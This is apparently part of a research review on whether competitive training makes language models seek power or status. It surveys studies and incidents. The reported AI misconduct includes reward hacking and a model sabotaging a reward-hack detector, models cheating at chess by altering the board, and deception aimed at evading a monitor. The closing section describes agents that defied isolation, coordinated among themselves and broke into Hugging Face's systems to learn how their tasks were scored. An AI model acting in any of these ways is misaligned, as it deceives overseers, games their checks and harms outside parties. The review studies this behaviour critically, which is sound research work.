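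Competition can also make a model safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites requests to try to get the defender to answer harmfully or to refuse something harmless. The game is zero-sum, and the defender earns reward by avoiding both mistakes. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

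Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's answers would all be safe if the game reached an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. In their simplified version of the game, refusing a request scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. If some request still led to a harmful answer, the attacker could exploit it, and the defender could then score higher by refusing. The proof defines safety by the scoring model's judgments, and real training may never reach the equilibrium. The method reduced the success rate of attacks on existing models by up to 95%, and it produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. Because one network plays both roles, the training also gives the model practice in writing attacks.

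*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets an agent against a monitor that looks for deception. The agent earns reward for apparent success but loses reward when the monitor exposes a deception and a separate verifier confirms it. Suppose that falsely claiming to have finished a purchase earns 1, and that getting caught, which happens 70% of the time, subtracts 2. The false claim then earns −0.4 on average, while admitting failure earns 0. The paper reports that its method mitigated deception 26.0% better than the strongest alternative on a role-playing task.

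This result differs from El and Zou's, as one would expect if models learn whatever succeeds under the rules. A simulated shopper couldn't check a product's features, so inventing them had no drawback, whereas the monitor could see everything the agent had done. Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents showed the limits of this approach. The deviator kept its agreements until late in the game, when its partners could no longer punish it effectively. A model that learned honesty only because a monitor punished lies might likewise deceive people when it could tell that no monitor was present.

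These experiments do not establish whether competition gave the models a desire for power. El and Zou, Ying and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the GameSmith researchers include no test of power-seeking among their main results. The main measures in the two safety studies are harmful answers and deception. A model could improve on both and still become either more or less interested in controlling others.

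### Whether the lessons spread

Ngo suggests that competitive training might leave lasting motives. For that to happen, behaviour learned in a contest would have to spread to other settings, as can happen after other kinds of narrow training. El and Zou note that Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning language models on narrow, unsafe data could make them harmful or deceptive in unrelated settings. In the best-known case, models learned to write insecure code without telling the user, and some then said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming.

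Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) found a similar effect after reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other situations it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and attempt sabotage. In one example cited in the monitoring study by Li and colleagues, a model that was supposed to build a detector for reward hacking wrote a plausible one designed to miss subtle cases.

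This result is good evidence that a narrow habit can spread to other behaviour, but only indirect evidence about competition. The model was cheating on a test and had no rival to beat. Its later behaviour was harmful, but sabotaging a detector doesn't require a wish for rank or deference. The researchers also gave the model the idea of cheating beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would pick up from trying to win.

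Learning a behaviour also seems to affect a model's general conduct much less when the training presents that behaviour as permitted rather than forbidden. When the Anthropic researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues found something comparable when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class.

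If the same holds for competition, bluffing in Werewolf may be fairly harmless, because all the players have agreed to it. El and Zou's sales task is more worrying, because training sometimes reinforced pitches that broke the model's instructions to stay truthful. But Qwen misrepresented the product in fewer than 2% of pitches, so it learned mostly from honest ones, whereas Betley and colleagues trained their models almost entirely on bad examples. Any dishonesty learned in the sales task might therefore spread to other tasks only weakly or not at all. El and Zou looked for harm only in the task on which they had trained each model, so their results don't show whether it spread.

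This kind of spread may happen because a language model has already learned to imitate many types of people. Adjusting it to write like someone who hides flaws from customers may be easier than teaching it to hide flaws in one situation and stay honest in every other. Competitive training might then push a model towards the character of a ruthless rival who wants to win at everything. But human writing also contains generous champions and people who compete hard and stay friends with their opponents. The character that training favours could depend on the game, the instructions and the kind of winning moves it rewards. This explanation is speculative, and it could account for almost any result unless researchers say in advance which character they expect.

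Ying and colleagues' experiment can't show whether competitive training would give a model a drive for status or dominance, because the agents' weights never changed. If an agent carried its rewritten instructions into a different task, it might deceive people there too, but removing the instructions would prevent this. A change in weights would be harder to find and reverse.

### The missing experiment

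To find out whether competition produces a general interest in rank or control, researchers would need to train copies of one model in ways that differ as little as possible, then test them somewhere else. A simple version could use El and Zou's method of copying selected outputs, with four groups:

| Group | What the model does | Which outputs training copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Plays mixed-motive games with named rivals | Those in which it finished ahead |
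| Own total | Plays the same games with the same rivals | Those in which it earned most |
| Chance | Plays the same games with the same rivals | A random selection |
| Solo | Solves reasoning problems alone | Correct answers |

The games would have to be mixed-motive because finishing ahead and earning the most are the same aim in a two-player zero-sum game. If the rivalry group later sought control more often than the own-total group, the cause would probably be the reward for relative payoff. If those two groups behaved alike but differed from the chance group, selecting successful play would matter more than selecting victories. If the chance group also differed from the solo group, writing and rereading the language of rivalry might be enough to change behavior without any reward.

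All four groups should train on the same amount of text, as GameSmith's groups did. Each would need several training runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one Werewolf task four times, the improvement ranged from 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points, so results from a single run per group could easily be misleading. The researchers should also compare the groups' reasoning ability, since a model that plans better may gain control more often just because it notices when control would be useful.

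The tests should then look nothing like the training games. In one, the model could be an office assistant that shares a computer with other assistants. The computer has enough capacity for everyone, but the model can spend time getting the right to approve the others' requests. That right would not help with its own work, and nobody has asked it to supervise anyone. In another test, the model could be told to earn as many points as it can, and then be offered either 8 points for itself and 10 for a stranger, or 5 for itself and 3 for the stranger. If it chose the second option, it would be giving up 3 points to end up with more than the stranger.

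A model that took control only when control helped with its task might be applying a strategy it had learned in training, or pursuing power as a means. A drive would become more plausible if the rivalry group repeatedly gave something up for control that didn't benefit it, using methods that weren't available in its training games. The researchers could then train the model further in the office, rewarding only its own completed work. A habit carried over from the games should fade as the model learned that approval rights were a waste of time. A drive might also fade, since this training changes the weights that would contain it, but it would probably fade more slowly or reappear in another form.

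If a test resembles a familiar type of story, a language model may write the part of the ambitious colleague, a problem that didn't arise with the apple-gathering agents. Researchers would need many versions of each test, most of them with no suggestion of office politics, and they should run them all on the original model first. If the behaviour appeared only when the wording suggested a power struggle, role-play would be the better explanation.

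The effects may also be small. Suppose the original model takes useless control in 1% of trials and the rivalry model does so in 1.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 7,700 trials with each model. El and Zou tested 1,024 messages for each condition, which is enough to detect a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% but not a difference this small. More trials would measure a particular trained model's behavior more precisely, but they wouldn't show that another training run would produce the same result.

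None of this needs a very large model. El and Zou trained each of theirs with a single pass through 1,024 examples, so a university laboratory could probably afford a first version. With training that short, though, a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because the rivalry group might not have learned any habit that could carry over from the training games to the office. Before running the office tests, the researchers should confirm that this group had learned to give up some of its own earnings in the training games in order to finish ahead.

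## Status and power behaviour observed in language models and groups of agents

A language model could learn to seek rank just by imitating the human writing it trained on, even if it never competed for anything. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think it is reasonable to assume that models can copy the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, and adapt them to new situations.

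If a finished model orders other agents around, the behaviour could come from competitive training, from the human writing it learned from, or from later training to follow instructions. Observing finished models can show whether they act as if rank mattered to them, but it can't separate these causes as a controlled training experiment could.

### A warning from ape-language research

The behaviour of language models is easy to misjudge. Summerfield and colleagues study claims that AI systems are "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She seemed to have invented a name, but researchers at the time tended to record the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

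The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange. Perhaps he had only learned that the treat would arrive if he kept signing.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use control conditions and state in advance which more mundane explanation they are trying to rule out. They also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do unasked. In one experiment they discuss, models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes cheated by changing the board position, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. This shows that the models would sometimes break rules to win, but they had been asked to win, so it is poor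 evidence of a drive for power.

### Deference to an assigned rank

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) tested whether models defer to rank. The method comes from a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, who told Air Force personnel that a partner held a different military rank. Both partners judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw each other's answers and could then change their own. People deferred more to partners they believed outranked them, although military rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

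In Barkett's version, two models read the same film review and each rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each was then shown its partner's background and both ratings, and gave a final rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. The instructions could describe one model as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". Barkett used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the older and less capable GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran about 500 trials in each condition.

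| Pair | Assigned rank | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
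| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Second is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Assigning different ranks to two copies of the same model produced a gap of 35 percentage points in how often they deferred. In pairs of different models, making the more capable GPT-4.1-nano senior cut its deference from 76% to 37% but left that of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo unchanged. Making GPT-3.5-turbo senior didn't reverse the hierarchy, and both models deferred about three-quarters of the time. Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh assigned status.

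The results support a weaker conclusion, because the abler model deferred almost as often as the other when the two had equal rank. Ability alone therefore produced no hierarchy. Barkett's main evidence for an effect of ability is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano in 78% of trials, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to its own copy in only 44%. But a model can't move towards a rating that matches its own, and two copies of one model probably agree more often than two different models do. More disagreement would give both models in a mixed pair more chances to defer, and both deference rates did rise in those pairs. The introductions also described the partner's credentials without naming the model, so a model had little besides one number to judge its partner's real ability by.

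GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74–78% of trials whatever its rank, so it may have ignored the labels. If so, the failed reversal is better evidence about this model than about whether status can outweigh ability. A better test would give senior rank to a weaker model known to respond to rank.

The experiment does fairly well on Summerfield and colleagues' criteria because it counts every trial and includes pairs of equal rank as a control. Barkett largely accepts the simpler explanation that the models were following instructions. In a pilot study that gave the models only credentials, the gap in deference was six points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The large gap appeared when the instructions stated whose judgement took precedence. Those instructions explicitly called for deference, unlike the prompts Nim's trainers gave him without realising it.

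Barkett also argues that models lack the human tendency to carry status from one field into another, but the ranks in the main experiment described expertise in the task the models were doing. To match Berger's design, a researcher would have to tell a model that its partner held an unrelated rank, such as admiral, and then see whether the model deferred to that partner about film reviews.

If it did, imitation would still be a possible cause. Barkett acknowledges that the models had almost certainly trained on Berger's study and the literature that followed it, and suggests testing models whose training text leaves out social psychology. Those models could still learn the same pattern from novels and office emails.

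The thesis warns of the dangers of status-seeking, but the models in its experiment could not gain, defend or lose a rank. The results concern how models treat an authority that someone else has appointed, which matters for anyone designing a team of agents. A senior model that disregards its partner may miss a useful correction, even if it is not seeking status.

### Attention and leadership on Moltbook

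Agents had more freedom on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People set up the agents, which can then post, comment and vote on one another's posts. Within days, screenshots spread showing agents founding a religion based on crustaceans and declaring hostility to humanity. Agents could also compete for comments and upvotes, which are something like status.

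Attention on Moltbook was very unequal. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) scored accounts by their connections, giving more weight to connections with well-connected accounts. Most accounts scored close to zero and a small group scored far higher, which the paper describes as a hierarchy with an influential elite. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) adds that the inequality came more from who received attention than from how heavily agents used each connection.

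However, attention can be unequal without a pecking order. A daily lottery makes a few people much richer than the rest, but the winners change each day. To find leaders, researchers have to check whether the same accounts stay on top.

Li, Li and Zhou made this check in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), using data up to 8 February. They ranked accounts separately for each day, using a measure that gives more weight to comments from influential accounts, and picked out those far above the rest. There were never more than nine such accounts, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts, though these recommendations disagreed with one another.

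The team's most relevant test was whether agents responded to upvotes. An agent that wanted approval should write more posts like its successful ones, as people who care about their standing would be expected to do. The team took groups of consecutive posts by the same agent and compared each group with the next. If the later posts were at all closer to the agent's most popular earlier posts than to its least popular ones, the difference was no greater than randomly shuffling the scores would produce.

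This is some evidence against a status motive, but an agent that never checks its scores, or can't remember them, would give the same result however much it valued approval. The test also examined only what agents wrote, so it would miss an agent that sought attention by posting more often. The data cover only 12 days, a short time for lasting leaders to emerge.

Agents on Moltbook had little chance to build relationships. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. About 86% of first contacts came from agents responding to new posts in their feeds. Alliances like those in Gavrilets and colleagues' model depend on repeated dealings with the same individuals, which were rare on the site.

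### How far people directed the agents

Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news outlet 404 Media reported that a security flaw let people post as any agent. This evidence contradicts Li and colleagues, who treat Moltbook as a society with no humans in the loop.

Ning Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. The software that runs most of these agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A perfectly regular account scores 0. Of 9,838 accounts, Li classes the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell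 in between.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, partly because Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during the study, and such a gap can make a regular agent look irregular. For example, an agent that posted every four hours would score more than 1.5 if the shutdown stretched one of its 20 gaps between posts to 48 hours and the calculation included that gap. The share of autonomous accounts also varied, from 9% around the shutdown to 48% just after the site restarted.

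Li uses the restart to validate the method, but describes it in two conflicting ways. In one, irregular accounts returned first because agents needed a person to log them back in. In the other, regular agents resumed before people did because they didn't need that help. People probably directed a large part of the activity, but nobody knows exactly how much.

Evidence of coordinated posting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main analysis of comment volume, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to automated scripts, probably run by one person, though the comments are varied enough that several people could have been running them.

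Two of these accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are also the most active commenters in Li and colleagues' data, with about 18% of all comments. They mostly commented on new posts with few upvotes, which may have spread attention more widely and made any lasting leaders harder to detect. The finding that Moltbook had no stable leaders therefore depends partly on what looks like one or more people flooding the site.

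The dramatic posts are even weaker evidence, because a person could write what an agent posted on Moltbook. Ning Li traced six widely noticed themes, including the religion and the hostility to humans, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. One group of 118 identical posts read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans" ("karma" is the site's points). A screenshot of one could easily look like evidence that agents were trading status and plotting against people. All 118 came from accounts with very irregular timing, and Li considers them ordinary spam.

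Regular timing also doesn't show that an agent chose its own aims, since an agent that seeks upvotes on a perfect schedule may be following its owner's instructions. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found through interviews that people who ran agents on the site influenced them mainly through instructions, source material and constraints, not by controlling individual posts. One user's agent said of this arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine".

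A controlled version of Moltbook could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give agents neutral instructions and a working memory of past scores, then assign upvotes to their posts at random. If agents wrote more of the kinds of posts that had received upvotes, they would be responding to approval. Showing that they valued approval for its own sake would require something like the persistence test, using approval that brought them no other benefit.

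### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

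OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means and were looking for another way to pass. The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated program scored the tasks, and less to steal answers.

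The agents developed something like a chain of command. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments that agents gave one another while it was active. Of 30 sampled agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator, often through intermediaries. Agents also developed signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, although their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

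One agent gave orders and others carried them out, as a leader and its followers would, but the situation explains this without any wish to lead. The agents shared an obstacle, dividing the work helped them tackle it, and one agent's success didn't require another's failure. In Gifting, by contrast, a gift helped a rival, and Hughes and colleagues' learners soon stopped giving. The coordinator's reasoning included a remark that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", which sounds more like concern about workload than about rank.

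Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to gain information for the group. An agent trying to finish ahead of the others would have no reason to do this. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds, because recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of resources and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but the investigation didn't cover training. As with Barkett's junior models, the agents' apparent deference to a superior could be a habit of following instructions in messages.

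The incident is still worrying because the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but sought access to systems anyway because it might help them pass. This was instrumental power-seeking, and it grew into a large joint operation without any apparent struggle for rank. A monitor that looked only for ambition or rivalry among agents could miss such an operation, since helpfulness was much of the reason these agents worked together.

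The incident also doesn't rule out that the coordinator wanted status, because a coordinator that enjoyed being in charge would have handed out useful work too. Researchers could test this by introducing a second agent that was better at the job and seeing whether the coordinator let it take over.

The investigation was much more systematic than a collection of anecdotes, because it covered about 1,300 transcripts and most of the messages. But this was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have made the agents seem more impressive, better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

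Much of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such text reflects what produces a model's behaviour. The transcripts also came mainly from agents that had used the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents active there during the attack quickly joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so this isn't the rate at which an average agent would take part.

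The incident was an accident, so there was no control group. Researchers could create one by giving the same models tasks that were possible to complete, or by telling them that the other agents were strangers working for someone else. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar episodes. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes. Removing the episodes that rewarded collaboration would show whether they made the agents ready to help one another. The same method could test for effects of competition, if the training included any.
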